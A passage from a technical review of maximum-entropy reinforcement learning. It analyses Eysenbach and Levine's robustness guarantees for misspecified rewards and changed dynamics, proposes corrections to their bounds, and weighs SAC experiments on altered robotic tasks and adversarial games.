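If the user in the earlier example also minds scratches on the table, their reward is r minus a penalty for scratching. This reward is never in the robust set, because the penalty lowers the average reward over actions and no increase elsewhere offsets it. The same is true whenever r overstates some rewards and understates none.

The guarantee still says something about such rewards, though. Adding a constant to r′ can always bring it into the set, and that constant comes off the guarantee. So for any reward r′ at all,

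π·r′ ≥ π·r − α KL(π‖u) − α log[ (1/n) Σₐ exp((r(a) − r′(a))/α) ].

If the two arms swap rewards, so that the first is worth 1 and the second 2, the last term is 0.43 and the guarantee for the softmax policy falls from 1.62 to 1.19. The policy actually earns 1.27, which is more than the greedy policy's 1 but less than the 1.5 from choosing uniformly at random.

An entropy bonus can help considerably when the reward is badly wrong about a few actions. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 are worth 0.5. The last action exploits a loophole, so the reward function gives it 1 although its true value is 0. A greedy agent always uses the loophole and earns 0. At α = 0.1, the softmax policy uses it about 60% of the time and earns 0.20. At α = 1, it uses the loophole 1.6% of the time and earns 0.49, where the inequality guarantees at least 0.489. The bonus protects the agent here because the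 other 99 actions outnumber the loophole. If half the actions exploited it, the policy at α = 1 would use it 62% of the time and earn only 0.19.

The 2021 paper has an example with continuous actions that shows how particular the set is. The action is a number between −10 and 10, and the reward includes a penalty of (a − a*)² for missing a desired action a*. The adversary moves the desired action by a distance d and also halves the penalty. If we apply the KL version at α = 1 and keep the desired action well away from the ends of the range, the changed reward is in the set when

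d² + ½ log(2π) ≤ log 20,

which allows d up to about 1.44. (The paper works with a limit of ε/T and puts the log 20 on the other side, but the integral it evaluates does not produce that term.) The halved penalty is essential. If a* starts in the middle of the range and the adversary only moves it, the average reward over all actions falls, so even the smallest shift is outside the set.

A reward outside the set does not necessarily make the policy fail. With no other reward in this example, the softmax policy is a bell curve centered on the old a* with a variance of 0.5. If the desired action moves by 1 and the penalty keeps its full strength, the average penalty rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The inequality above allows for a far greater loss because its last term depends on how much the reward has fallen for every action, including actions at the far end of the range, which the policy almost never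 takes.

This limits how useful the theorem is for misspecified rewards in practice. Eysenbach and Levine mention learned and misspecified rewards as possible applications, and Brekelmans and colleagues mention learning from human preferences. To use the guarantee, a designer would have to know roughly how the errors are distributed over actions. The set may well contain the true reward if the training reward is too high mainly for actions that the trained policy favours and too low for others, but the theorem guarantees little if the training reward is too high across a wide range of actions.

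### Entropy, not modes

The guarantee depends only on the policy's expected reward and entropy, not on how many peaks the policy has. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 has the same entropy, about −0.19 nats, as an even mixture of two well-separated bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both policies earn the same expected reward, they have the same guarantee.

The two policies can nevertheless earn very different rewards after a particular change. Suppose actions range from −2 to 2, and every action that either policy is likely to take has a reward of 1. One policy has a single peak at −1, and the other has two narrower peaks at −1 and 1. An adversary then cuts the reward to 0 for all actions between −1.5 and −0.5. The policy with one peak now earns about 0.01, while the policy with two peaks earns 0.5. At α = 0.1, the inequality guarantees each policy about −0.02,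 which is nearly exact for the policy with one peak but does not reflect the benefit of the second peak.

The guarantee is the same because the constraint depends on how many actions lose reward, not on where they are. The adversary could instead cut the reward in two intervals half as wide, around −1 and 1. The policy with two peaks would then earn about 0.01, and the policy with one broad peak would earn 0.21. Having two distinct options helps if the change affects only one region of actions, as a barrier does. The theorem's adversary is not limited to one region, so the theorem does not support the 2017 argument that learning several ways of doing a task makes an agent more robust.

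### Searching for an unknown task

A second theorem from the 2019 paper does depend on covering every option. It has no adversary. Instead, the agent does not know which task it has to do, and only has a belief p(i) about how likely each one is. It makes one attempt after another with the same policy until it succeeds. If its policy attempts task i with probability π(i), success takes 1/π(i) attempts on average when i is the true task, so the expected number of attempts is

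Σᵢ p(i)/π(i).

Minimising this with a Lagrange multiplier, as for the softmax policy, gives π(i) proportional to √p(i). MaxEnt RL produces this policy at α = 1 if the reward for attempting task i is ½ log p(i).

Suppose the cookie from earlier is in the left jar with probability 0.9 and in the right jar with probability 0.1. The best policy opens the left jar 75% of the time and needs 1.6 attempts on average. Matching the probabilities, by opening the left jar 90% of the time, takes 2 attempts on average, the same as choosing a jar by coin toss. Always opening the left jar takes one attempt if the cookie is there but never succeeds if the cookie is in the right jar, so its average is infinite.

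Eysenbach and Levine checked the result on ten simulated problems with five possible tasks each. The agent received only noisy versions of the reward, and it converged to the best policy. This confirms the mathematics, but the reward in the experiment was set to ½ log p(i), and an ordinary reward function need not be related in this way to what the designer is unsure about.

The result also requires the agent to forget its failures. An agent that remembered opening the left jar would try the right one next, and would need only 1.1 attempts on average. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. For tasks with many steps, they also assume that some policy produces complete routes in proportion to √p, and they do not show how to find the reward for that policy without already knowing the policy. They argue that MaxEnt RL always minimises the expected number of attempts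 for some belief about the task, which might explain why it works well in practice. But that belief follows from the reward function and the temperature, and it may have little to do with the tasks the agent will face.

Within these limits, the theorem gives a reason to keep several modes that is missing from the adversarial guarantee. A policy that gives no probability to one of the possible tasks has an infinite expected number of attempts, however high its entropy is. Entropy also does not measure how well a policy searches. A policy that opens the left jar 75% of the time has the same entropy as one that opens it 25% of the time, but the first takes 1.6 attempts on average and the second takes 3.7.

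## Does the protection extend to changed dynamics?

The protection extends to changed dynamics, but only in a limited way. The main theorem in Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 paper extends the guarantee for changed rewards to changed dynamics. However, the agent has to train on a transformed reward, and the printed theorem omits a factor that, once included, makes the guarantee much smaller. The theorem also doesn't cover a barrier that always stops the puck, although the paper opens with a barrier.

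### The theorem

Take a task with dynamics p, episodes of T steps and a reward r that is always positive, and set the temperature α to 1. The agent trains on the pessimistic reward

r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(p(·|s, a)).

Here H(p(·|s, a)) is the entropy of the next state, which measures how random the dynamics are after action a in state s. Because of the logarithm, a drop in reward from 2 to 1 matters as much as a drop from 200 to 100. Eysenbach and Levine explain the entropy term by suggesting that a policy that visits states with random dynamics is harder for an adversary to exploit.

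An adversary then replaces p with other dynamics p̃. In each state s, this has a cost,

c(s) = log ∬ [ p(s′|s, a) / p̃(s′|s, a) ] da ds′,

where the integral covers all actions and all next states. The cost is high if p̃ makes a likely transition very unlikely. We add up the costs over an episode and average the total over the episodes that the policy produces under the original dynamics. The robust set contains every p̃ for which this average is at most ε, the adversary's budget. As in the reward theorem, the limit applies only on average, not in every state.

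Write J(π; p, r) for the MaxEnt objective of policy π with dynamics p and reward r. According to the theorem, every p̃ in the robust set satisfies

J(π; p̃, r) ≥ T exp(J(π; p, r̄)).

A corollary gives the same lower bound on expected reward without the entropy bonus when the adversary chooses the dynamics from this set and the reward from the set in the reward theorem.

### Turning a change of dynamics into a change of reward

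We can calculate the average return under p̃ from episodes that follow p, if we weight each episode by how much more or less likely p̃ makes it. The weight is the product of p̃/p over all the steps. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Applying the same inequality to the rewards within an episode gives

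log(return under p̃) ≥ log T + E[ Σₜ ( (1/T) log r(sₜ, aₜ) − Δₜ ) ],

where Δₜ = log p − log p̃ for the transition at step t, and the average is over episodes under p.

On the right-hand side, the agent moves under the original dynamics, and the adversary's change appears as an amount Δₜ subtracted from the reward. The rest of the proof follows the proof of the reward theorem, except that Δₜ depends on the next state as well as the action. In each state, the average of −Δₜ is at least the joint entropy of the action and the next state, minus the cost c(s). The joint entropy is the policy's entropy plus the average entropy of the next state, which gives both entropy terms in the theorem.

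The costs add up to at most ε on average, so this argument proves

return under p̃ ≥ T exp(J(π; p, r̄) − ε).

The printed theorem omits the −ε term because Eysenbach and Levine's proof replaces the limit on the adversary with a penalty but drops the constant that belongs with it. The correction and the following test case are our own. Suppose an episode has one step, ten actions that all earn 1, and only one possible next state, so the adversary cannot change anything. The pessimistic reward is zero, and a uniformly random policy has a MaxEnt objective of log 10. The printed theorem then implies that the agent scores at least 10, but the agent earns 1, or 3.3 with the entropy bonus. The penalty for leaving these dynamics unchanged is also log 10, and subtracting it gives the correct value of 1.

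For a fixed ε, the correction lowers every policy's guarantee by the same factor, so training on r̄ still maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return. The bound can be loose even when the dynamics do not change. For example, rewards that alternate between 1 and 9 average 5, but the logarithm replaces this average with the geometric mean, 3.

### How large is the adversary's budget?

Eysenbach and Levine also give a formula for ε:

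ε = T × E[ H(p̃(·|s, a)) + H(π(·|s)) ] ≥ T × E[ H(π(·|s)) ].

If the robust set is at least as large as the policy's entropy, raising the temperature should enlarge the set. Many MaxEnt RL implementations automatically adjust the temperature to meet a constraint on the policy's entropy. Eysenbach and Levine interpret that constraint as a minimum size for the robust set.

The inequality comes from dropping the entropy of the next state, which is valid only if that entropy is not negative. The lemma assumes discrete actions, but its proof relies on discrete states. With continuous states, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an entropy of −0.88 nats, so the inequality can fail. With continuous actions, the policy's entropy can also be negative, which can make the lower bound on ε negative and therefore uninformative.

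If we put this formula for ε into the corrected guarantee, the policy's entropy cancels, because it raises J(π; p, r̄) and ε by the same amount. Extra entropy can therefore raise the guarantee over a fixed robust set or enlarge the set, but the same nats cannot do both.

The proof also contains a simpler guarantee that doesn't involve the policy's entropy. The average of Δₜ is the KL divergence from p to p̃ for the actions the policy takes. If the adversary can change the dynamics of every action by a KL divergence of up to κ, any policy has a return of at least

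T exp( E[ (1/T) Σₜ log r(sₜ, aₜ) ] − Tκ ).

The best policy by this measure maximises the average of log r, without an entropy bonus. This is only a lower bound, so it doesn't prove that entropy is useless against such an adversary. Eysenbach and Levine leave open how their robust set relates to the more conventional sets based on KL divergence, and they acknowledge that MaxEnt RL may not be robust to those.

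### A shifted next state

In the paper's worked example, the state s and action a are numbers between −10 and 10. The next state is As + Ba plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, where A and B are constants. The adversary shifts the next state by β and increases the standard deviation of the noise to √2. The reward is s². Because the noise is the same everywhere, the pessimistic reward simplifies to (2/T) log |s|.

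Eysenbach and Levine conclude that the robust set contains every shift β for which

½β² + log(8√π) + log 20 ≤ ε.

With no shift, the left side is already 5.65 nats. This is the value for a single step, while ε limits the total over the whole episode, so the right side should be ε/T. For an episode of 100 steps, ε would have to reach 565 nats before the set covered any shift.

The paper does not check whether a policy can reach such a budget, and the arithmetic in the rest of this example is our own. On an interval of width 20, the policy's entropy is at most log 20, or 3.00 nats, so the lower bound on ε never reaches 5.65 nats per step. The exact formula adds the entropy of the next state, which is also at most 3.00 nats. The total can reach 5.99 nats, enough for a shift of up to 0.83, but only if the policy chooses its actions uniformly at random and so ignores the task.

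The constant in the paper is also too large. Recomputing the integral gives log √(8π) instead of log(8√π). With this constant, the dynamics without a shift use 4.61 nats per step, which is still more than the budget of 3.00. No dynamics in this example can use less, if we ignore states near the ends of the range, so the robust set would be empty.

Unchanged dynamics still count as a change of log(20 × 20), or 5.99 nats, because p/p̃ is 1 for every action and next state. So even with the exact formula, only a uniformly random policy's robust set could include its training environment. The entropy version of the reward theorem has a similar defect, because its robust set excludes the original reward.

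The corrected guarantee holds for any budget, but it becomes very weak in long episodes. For a uniformly random policy and a shift of β = 1, each step subtracts 5.11 nats and the entropies of the action and next state add back only 4.41, so the guarantee halves at every step. After 100 steps it has fallen by a factor of about 10³⁰, while the simpler KL guarantee falls by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over the same steps. The true return may fall far less, since an agent that observes each new state can often correct for a shift.

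### What the agent has to train on

The theorem applies only if every reward is positive. A robot that receives no reward until the puck reaches the goal has a pessimistic reward of minus infinity until then. A designer can add a constant to make all the rewards positive, but the choice of constant affects the result. Adding 2 to rewards of −1 and 1 gives 1 and 3, which differ by a factor of three, while adding 100 gives 99 and 101, which are almost the same on a logarithmic scale.

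The factor 1/T gives the reward little weight in long episodes. Multiplying the objective by T gives the policy's entropy a weight of T relative to log r. Suppose an agent can earn 10 or 1 at each of 100 steps, and its choices don't affect later steps. The policy that maximises the guarantee takes the better action only 50.6% of the time. This fits Eysenbach and Levine's observation that MaxEnt RL is robust only with relatively large entropy coefficients, but it shows how much reward the agent may have to give up.

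The entropy of the next state can dominate the reward in the same way. In a 100-step episode, one extra coin toss in the dynamics adds as much to the pessimistic reward as multiplying that step's reward by 2¹⁰⁰. An agent trained on r̄ would therefore seek out random parts of its environment, unless the dynamics are equally random everywhere. If they aren't, the designer needs to know the dynamics or have a good model of them to calculate the entropy term, which Eysenbach and Levine list as a limitation.

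Eysenbach and Levine also read the theorem in reverse, so that anyone who uses MaxEnt RL is implicitly solving a robust problem for some other reward. If the agent trains on an ordinary reward r₀ and the dynamics are equally random everywhere, the other reward is proportional to exp(T r₀). With T = 100 steps, a difference of 0.1 in r₀ becomes a factor of about 22,000. They suggest that this connection may help explain why MaxEnt policies have often been robust in practice. But a guarantee for exp(T r₀) implies little about performance on r₀ itself, for which, as noted earlier, they claim no robustness.

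### When the adversary can change every action

A barrier that always stops the puck gives zero probability to a transition that used to happen, so its penalty is infinite and no finite budget covers it. A leaky barrier has a finite penalty. Suppose each of two routes normally lets the puck through 99% of the time, and a barrier reduces this to 1% on the left. The penalty is then 4.62 nats, compared with 1.39 for unchanged dynamics. A robot that chooses its route by coin toss still gets the puck through half the time, but the corrected guarantee is only about 2% of the original geometric-mean return.

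Randomising helps this robot because the barrier affects only one of its actions. Many standard methods in robust reinforcement learning assume a stronger adversary. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, define a separate set of possible dynamics P(s, a) for every state and action. The agent then learns the worst-case values

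Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over p in P(s, a) of E[V(s′)].

In their experiments, P(s, a) contains three versions of a simulator, such as a cart balancing poles of different lengths. Each update uses the version that gives the lowest value for the next state.

If the adversary can choose the worst dynamics for each action independently, a property called (s, a)-rectangularity, each action has a fixed worst-case value. A deterministic policy that always takes the action with the highest such value is then optimal. If the adversary instead has to divide a limited amount of change between the actions in a state, the best policy may be stochastic. Eysenbach and Levine's adversary is of this second kind, because they measure its changes to the dynamics by adding them up across all actions.

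Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, an extended version of the 2021 paper that derives regularisers from robust sets, also study this kind of adversary. In each state, their adversary can move the rewards by a Euclidean distance of up to α_r and the transition probabilities by up to α_P. The robust value of a policy is then its ordinary value with a penalty at every step of

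‖π(·|s)‖ × (α_r + γ α_P ‖V‖),

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared robust values over all states. The part for uncertain rewards depends only on the policy, while the part for uncertain dynamics also depends on the values of the states. Redirecting the agent to a different state does more damage when there is more value to lose. Derman and colleagues conclude that regularising the policy alone accounts for uncertain rewards but not for uncertain dynamics.

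Eysenbach and Levine's result is compatible with this because it is an inequality for an unusual robust set, whereas Derman and colleagues prove an exact equivalence for a more standard one. Derman and colleagues call the earlier connection weak and object that it treats changes in reward and dynamics separately, which leaves unclear how robust the policy is when an adversary controls both.

The best policy depends on the size of the values. For example, let γ = 0.99, α_r = 0 and α_P = 0.001, and suppose one of two actions has a Q-value 1 higher than the other. If ‖V‖ is 500, the penalty's weight is about 0.5, and the best policy always takes the better action. If ‖V‖ is 2,000, the weight is about 2, and the best policy randomises, as it did in the two-armed example with d = 2. A designer who uses an entropy bonus with a fixed temperature has to choose the bonus's weight without knowing these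 values.

The exact penalty can also be too conservative. If a task has 100 states that are all worth 200, no valid change in the dynamics can affect the agent's future value, yet ‖V‖ is 2,000 and the penalty is as large as before. This happens because the robust set includes changes that leave transition probabilities that don't sum to 1. According to Derman and colleagues, later work that excludes such changes produces less conservative policies but needs more computation.

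The method is much faster than solving the adversary's problem at every update. On a five-by-five grid, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with standard robust optimisation. However, the proof that the method converges covers only small changes to the dynamics. With 100 states and γ = 0.99, α_P has to be below about 0.001. It also cannot exceed the smallest transition probability in the state, so if any next state cannot be reached from that state, the proof covers no uncertainty about the dynamics.

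## How did trained policies fare when their environment was altered?

In simulation, agents trained with a large enough entropy bonus have usually coped better with altered environments than agents trained for reward alone. Eysenbach and Levine ran the most varied of these tests, changing obstacles, positions, masses and rewards after training. They trained their agents on ordinary task rewards instead of the pessimistic reward, so the experiments test MaxEnt RL as people normally use it, not the guarantee for changed dynamics.

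| Task | Change after training | Entropy coefficient α | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a puck | New obstacle | 0.01 against 0.00001 | 100 episodes from one starting state |
| Pressing a button | Shifted button | 10 against 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10 episodes |
| Walking and running | Different body mass | 0.0001 and a larger value | 30 episodes for each of 5 training runs |
| Pushing a puck | Puck displaced after 20 steps | Several values | 100 episodes per size of displacement |
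| Inserting a peg | Hole in the worst position | Not given | Success rate for each size of shift |
| Four standard control tasks | Worst-case reward | 0.2 | 5 training runs |

### A blocked route and a misplaced button

In the pushing task, the new obstacle was a diagonal row of three blocks, about 13 centimetres long and roughly halfway between the puck's starting position and the goal. The MaxEnt policy often got the puck around it, while the policy trained for reward alone almost always hit it.

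In their main text, Eysenbach and Levine call the baseline TD3, a successor to DDPG that also learns a deterministic policy. In the appendix, however, they say they ran the same SAC code for both agents and only reduced the entropy coefficient for the baseline. If so, only the entropy bonus varied, and other differences between SAC and TD3 cannot explain the result.

The 100 episodes are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all began in the same state and a nearly deterministic policy made practically the same attempt each time. Its failures show that the obstacle blocked the one route it had learned, but an obstacle elsewhere on the table might not have. The paper also doesn't report the number of training runs for this test or the next one.

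In the button test, a simulated arm had to press a button on a box. According to their appendix, Eysenbach and Levine shifted the button's position in the robot's observations, though elsewhere they write that they moved the box. The effect is similar to moving the box without updating the robot's observations. The MaxEnt policy pressed the button from many poses and tolerated the shift better than the baseline, which always used the same pose.

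### Heavier bodies, displaced pucks and shifted holes

Eysenbach and Levine also compared SAC with PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two methods designed for robustness that Tessler and colleagues published in 2019. Both train the agent against a second player that interferes with its actions. The trained agents had to control simulated robots, such as the one-legged Hopper, whose masses differed from those in training. SAC with a large entropy coefficient did at least about as well as both methods, and it needs no second player.

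The specialised methods use DDPG, which is older than SAC, so SAC might have done well for reasons unrelated to entropy. To check this, Eysenbach and Levine gave these methods networks as large as SAC's, a second critic, or five times as much exploration noise. None of these changes helped much overall, although PR-MDP with larger networks became the best method for Hopper at high masses. The second critic generally made results worse, perhaps because it weakened the adversary. Eysenbach and Levine tested each change separately, so SAC's advantage could still depend on several of them together. SAC with an entropy coefficient of 0.0001 is a better control, because only the coefficient differs from the successful version. Eysenbach and Levine claim competitive results only for the large coefficient.

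In another test, the puck was moved in a random direction 20 steps into each episode. All the policies did well when the puck was left alone, but only the policy with the highest temperature coped with large displacements. The robot could see the puck's new position, so it did not need to choose routes at random to recover. A deterministic policy could also have recovered if it had learned what to do from that position.

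Peg insertion is the only one of these tests of changed dynamics in which the experimenters searched for the worst change. They used CMA-ES, an optimisation method, to try a batch of hole positions and concentrate the next batch around those where the policy did worst. For small shifts of the hole, both policies succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the MaxEnt policy still inserted the peg, and neither policy succeeded at larger shifts.

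The search may have been less effective against the MaxEnt policy. A stochastic policy succeeds at the same hole position on some attempts and fails on others, so the search needs many episodes to tell how bad a position is. If a policy succeeds half the time, the success rate measured over ten episodes has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Eysenbach and Levine do not report how many episodes they ran for each position. The adversary also had to choose one position before the episode began, so it could not react to the peg's movements.

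The MaxEnt policy reportedly took many different routes to the hole. But when the hole has moved, every route to its old position ends in the wrong place. Small random movements near the end may have mattered more, because they let the peg slide over the surface until it reaches the opening. A policy with a single broad peak could make these movements just as well as one with several peaks.

### Training on the wrong reward

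In the test with worst-case rewards, Eysenbach and Levine compared SAC with SVG-0, which trains a stochastic policy without an entropy bonus, and with fictitious play, which chooses an adversarial reward for each update. SAC and SVG-0 both earned high returns on the original reward, but only SAC did well on the worst-case reward.

This result was almost inevitable because the test scored the agents on nearly the same objective that SAC maximises. The worst-case reward is r − log π(a|s), which averages to the expected reward plus the policy's entropy. The test gave entropy five times the weight that SAC gave it in training. If one agent's action noise is ten times narrower than another's in each of six joints, it scores 6 × ln 10, or about 13.8, points lower than the other at every step, however well it does the task. The experiment confirms that SAC maximises its objective but shows little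 about the mistakes that designers make.

Husain and colleagues tested reward errors that a designer might plausibly make. They trained SAC on a faulty reward and measured its performance on the true one over 1,000 episodes. One task was to swing up a pendulum and balance it. The true reward is near 0 when the pendulum is balanced and about −10 when it hangs still. They added about 5 to every reward of −5 or less, which greatly reduced the penalty for hanging still. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they added about 3 to every reward of zero or less, so the agent received about the same reward for standing still as for running forward with a true reward of 3.

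In both tasks, a moderate entropy weight led to a higher true reward than no entropy bonus. Performance fell at the higher weights of 1 for the pendulum and 2.5 for the runner.

This benefit does not follow from the reward theorem. The faulty rewards err only by overstating the value of bad behaviour, so the true reward is outside the robust set, as is the penalty for scratching the table.

Better exploration is a more likely explanation. Kitamura and Yonetani (2021) repeated the pendulum test in *ShinRL*, a software library for analysing reinforcement learning algorithms, using a version of SAC for discrete actions. They also found that a moderate increase in the entropy weight improved performance. The agents' stored experience showed that agents with more entropy had tried a wider range of states and actions during training.

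Both groups designed the faulty pendulum reward so that swinging up was still the best behaviour, so an agent that fully mastered the faulty task would also have done well on the true one. The agents without an entropy bonus probably did badly because they settled for an easier behaviour, as some of the DDPG snakes did in 2017 when they swam backwards. The pendulum test therefore measures how well an agent avoids settling this way while learning, not how well a finished policy copes with a changed reward.

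In a similar test, an entropy bonus did not prevent a severe failure. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents using PPO with an entropy bonus. They added random shifts to the training reward so that moving backwards could also earn reward, then measured performance on the original reward over five training runs. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the average return was 2,862 after normal training but −260 after training with shifts of size 3. Returns also fell sharply on HalfCheetah, but less on Hopper and Humanoid. Every agent in these experiments had a regulariser, so the results cannot show whether the entropy bonus helped.

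The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose also suggests that the problem lies in learning. They subtract a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the training reward, where Φ is a learned function of the state. This term changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it cannot affect which policy is best, with or without an entropy bonus. Yet subtracting it raised the Walker2d return from −260 to −188, and adding it back a quarter at a time gradually reversed the gain. Because the best policy stayed the same, the improvement must have come from making learning easier.

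### SAC against newer methods, and on a real robot

Recent research uses SAC as a baseline for methods that add an adversary to training. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared plain SAC with their own method, RACER, on four simulated tasks: running with a two-legged walker, running with a cheetah-like body, standing with a one-legged hopper, and balancing a pole. They averaged the return over a range of masses, friction levels and similar properties, using five training runs per method. RACER was more robust than SAC on all four tasks. It weakens its adversary when the agent is close to falling, and it discourages disagreement between SAC's two critics. RACER also keeps SAC's entropy bonus, so the comparison shows only that the bonus leaves room for improvement.

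Wu and colleagues also give final scores against an adversary trained to defeat each finished policy, but SAC's scores come from episodes with no adversary. On the walker's running task, SAC averaged 261 undisturbed, while RACER averaged 300 under attack. This suggests that RACER learned the task better, but it does not show how much SAC's score would have dropped under attack. Scores also varied widely between training runs. On the hopper's standing task, SAC's mean score was 119, with a standard deviation of 160.

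The best-known evidence from a real robot comes from Minitaur, a small four-legged machine that Haarnoja and colleagues trained with SAC on flat ground. In 2018 they reported that it could also walk on a slope, push through wooden blocks and go down steps without further training. Eysenbach and Levine cite a 2019 paper on this robot as evidence that MaxEnt policies tend to be robust. But Haarnoja and colleagues did not test a robot trained without an entropy bonus on the same terrain, so the demonstration cannot show how much the bonus contributed.

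### What could explain the difference

Eysenbach and Levine attribute their results mainly to MaxEnt policies learning many ways to do a task, so that some still work when a change to the environment defeats others. The routes plotted for the pushing test fit this explanation. But SAC's usual policy has only one peak in each state, so these routes probably came from small random deviations that added up. The test therefore provides no evidence that several peaks in one state make a policy more robust.

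Eysenbach and Levine tested whether adding noise to an ordinary policy works as well as MaxEnt training. In a simulated navigation task, an agent had to travel from the upper left of a map to the lower right, losing 10 points for every step in a danger zone near the start. After training, they put an L-shaped obstacle in its way. The policy trained for reward alone always hit the obstacle. When they added Gaussian noise to its actions, it could get around the obstacle, but the noise also pushed it into the danger zone. The MaxEnt policy often avoided both, because its actions varied little near the danger zone and more in the second half of the journey.

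The softmax formula explains this. Near a peak of the soft Q-function with width w, the policy is roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of w√α. Where small errors sharply reduce the return, the peak is narrow, so the policy varies less. At α = 0.25, a width of 0.2 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a width of 2 gives 1.0. A constant amount of noise would be too large for the narrow peak or too small for the wide one. But the experiment does not rule out that the right amount of constant noise would have worked as well as the entropy bonus on an open table with no danger zone.

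Another possible cause is that a policy with more entropy visits more states during training, so it has practised in more of the situations that a disturbance can create. This is the simplest explanation for the displaced puck, and Haarnoja and colleagues gave a similar one for their Lego-stacking arm in 2018. The agent also learns the consequences of its own noise. If it often strays by a few centimetres, a path close to a ledge has a poor average return, so the agent learns to keep its distance. Eysenbach and Levine similarly say that noisy actions in training prepare a policy for disturbances.

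Differences between algorithms matter most when SAC is compared with methods built on DDPG, as in the test with altered masses, and least when the same SAC code is run with two entropy coefficients. Even then, changing the coefficient alters the policy's randomness, the range of its training data and the ease of learning at once. Such a test can show that the bonus caused the improvement, but not through which of these changes.

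### Why the temperature had to be high

A small amount of randomness may not change the outcome. If the puck drifts sideways by an independent random amount at each step, with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, its typical drift after 50 steps is √50, or about 7 millimetres. The puck has to drift at least 65 millimetres to get around a 13-centimetre barrier centred on its path, and a typical drift that large would take a standard deviation of about 9 millimetres per step. A policy that corrects its course would need even more noise.

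The temperature also limits how much worse an alternative route can be before the agent stops taking it. At the pushing test's α of 0.01, the agent would almost never take a route whose return was 0.1 lower. This α counts as large only because an open table offers many routes of almost equal value. If the only way around the obstacle had been a detour with a much lower return, the same policy would rarely have taken it.

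The coefficients in the button and pushing tests differed by a factor of 1,000, but this is weak evidence of which policy was more random, because the effect of α depends on the size of the rewards. Entropy would be easier to compare, provided that all the actions have the same scale. Wu and colleagues let their SAC baseline adjust α automatically until its entropy reached −1 nat per action dimension, a common default. A bell curve with that entropy has a standard deviation of about 0.09, on a scale where actions usually run from −1 to 1. SAC with this default may therefore produce much less randomness than Eysenbach and Levine had in mind when they warned that robustness requires a relatively large coefficient.

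Normal training does little to help a designer choose α. In the displaced-puck test, the policies looked about equally good until the disturbance, so a designer could not have told from their original returns which one was robust. Raising α as far as possible isn't safe either, as the pendulum and runner results showed. The designer has to test several temperatures on disturbances like those expected in use.

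### Sampling actions or using the mean

Engineers often replace a trained stochastic policy with its mean action, because random movements reduce the reward somewhat. None of the 2021 experiments tested the same trained policy both with random actions and with its mean action, but the results of such a test would depend on what makes the policy robust.

If the benefit comes from taking varied routes, a policy that always takes its mean action loses it. Suppose a stochastic policy gets past a particular obstacle on 60% of attempts. In a deterministic simulator, the mean-action version of that policy, started from the same state each time, either always gets past the obstacle or never does. As with the blocked puck, this is a serious weakness against an adversary who knows the route, but not necessarily against randomly placed obstacles.

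The peg would have a similar problem, because without random movements it may keep pressing on the same spot beside the hole. But if the benefit comes from wider experience or safer paths, much of it should remain, because the mean action comes from the same trained network. For example, after someone displaces the puck, the mean-action policy can still use what it learned about the new position.

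Taking the mean action can also fail when a policy has several peaks in one state. If the policy is equally likely to push the puck left or right of an obstacle, the mean action may send the puck straight into the obstacle. The designer could choose the highest peak instead, but the robot would then always push the puck past the same side.

An easy way to separate these causes would be to run each trained policy both with sampled actions and with a single fixed action per state. If only the sampled version gets around a new barrier, the robot needs to sample its actions when it is used. If both versions recover equally well from a displaced puck, what they learned in training is probably enough without sampling.

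### How to test the number of modes

No experiment described here fully isolates the effect of the number of modes on a policy's robustness. Doing so would require comparing policies that differ in their number of modes but have the same expected reward in the original environment, the same entropy in each state, the same training data and the same value estimates. The policies would also have to choose actions in the same way after training.

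One way would be to train a single soft Q-function and build two policies from it without further learning. One policy would be an even mixture of two narrow bell curves, one for pushing left and one for pushing right. The other would be a single bell curve, twice as wide as each narrow one, that pushes mostly left. As shown earlier, these policies have the same entropy if the narrow curves barely overlap. The task would need a broad range of equally good actions on each side so that the wider curve does not lose reward. The experimenter would also have to check that the policies' entropies stay equal along the whole route, because small early differences can lead to different states.

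The obstacles should vary too. An obstacle that blocks the whole left side would favour the policy with two modes. Two small obstacles, one at the centre of each narrow curve, could favour the single broad curve, as in the earlier example with altered rewards. The experimenter should therefore choose the obstacles before seeing the policies' routes, and report both the average success rate and the rate for the worst obstacle. Several independent training runs are also needed, since a single deterministic policy may happen to learn the one route that an obstacle blocks.

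## Does the entropy bonus help against an adversary who responds to the policy?

An entropy bonus makes an agent harder to predict, which helps against an opponent who would otherwise learn its one habitual move. The bonus doesn't make the agent choose its moves in the proportions that protect it best, though two players who both train with a bonus at a low temperature can come close. The bonus is a much weaker defence when the adversary falsifies the agent's observations or interferes with its motors. In published tests of such attacks, plain SAC often lost nearly all its return, while versions trained with an adversary usually kept much more.

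### Randomising in the right proportions

The table shows a zero-sum game in which two players choose at the same time. The row player receives the amount shown, and the column player loses the same amount.

| | Column one | Column two |
|---|---|---|
| Row one | 2 | −1 |
| Row two | −1 | 1 |

A row player who always picks the same row is easy to exploit. The opponent picks column two against row one and column one against row two, so the row player gets −1 either way. Choosing the row by coin toss earns 0.5 on average against column one and 0 against column two, so it guarantees an average of at least 0.

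If the row player chooses row one with probability p, the average payoff is 3p − 1 against column one and 1 − 2p against column two. The policy guarantees the smaller of these, which is highest at p = 0.4, where both equal 0.2. This policy is the row player's part of the Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. A policy's exploitability is the equilibrium payoff of 0.2 minus the payoff the policy guarantees. It is 1.2 for either fixed row and 0.2 for the coin toss.

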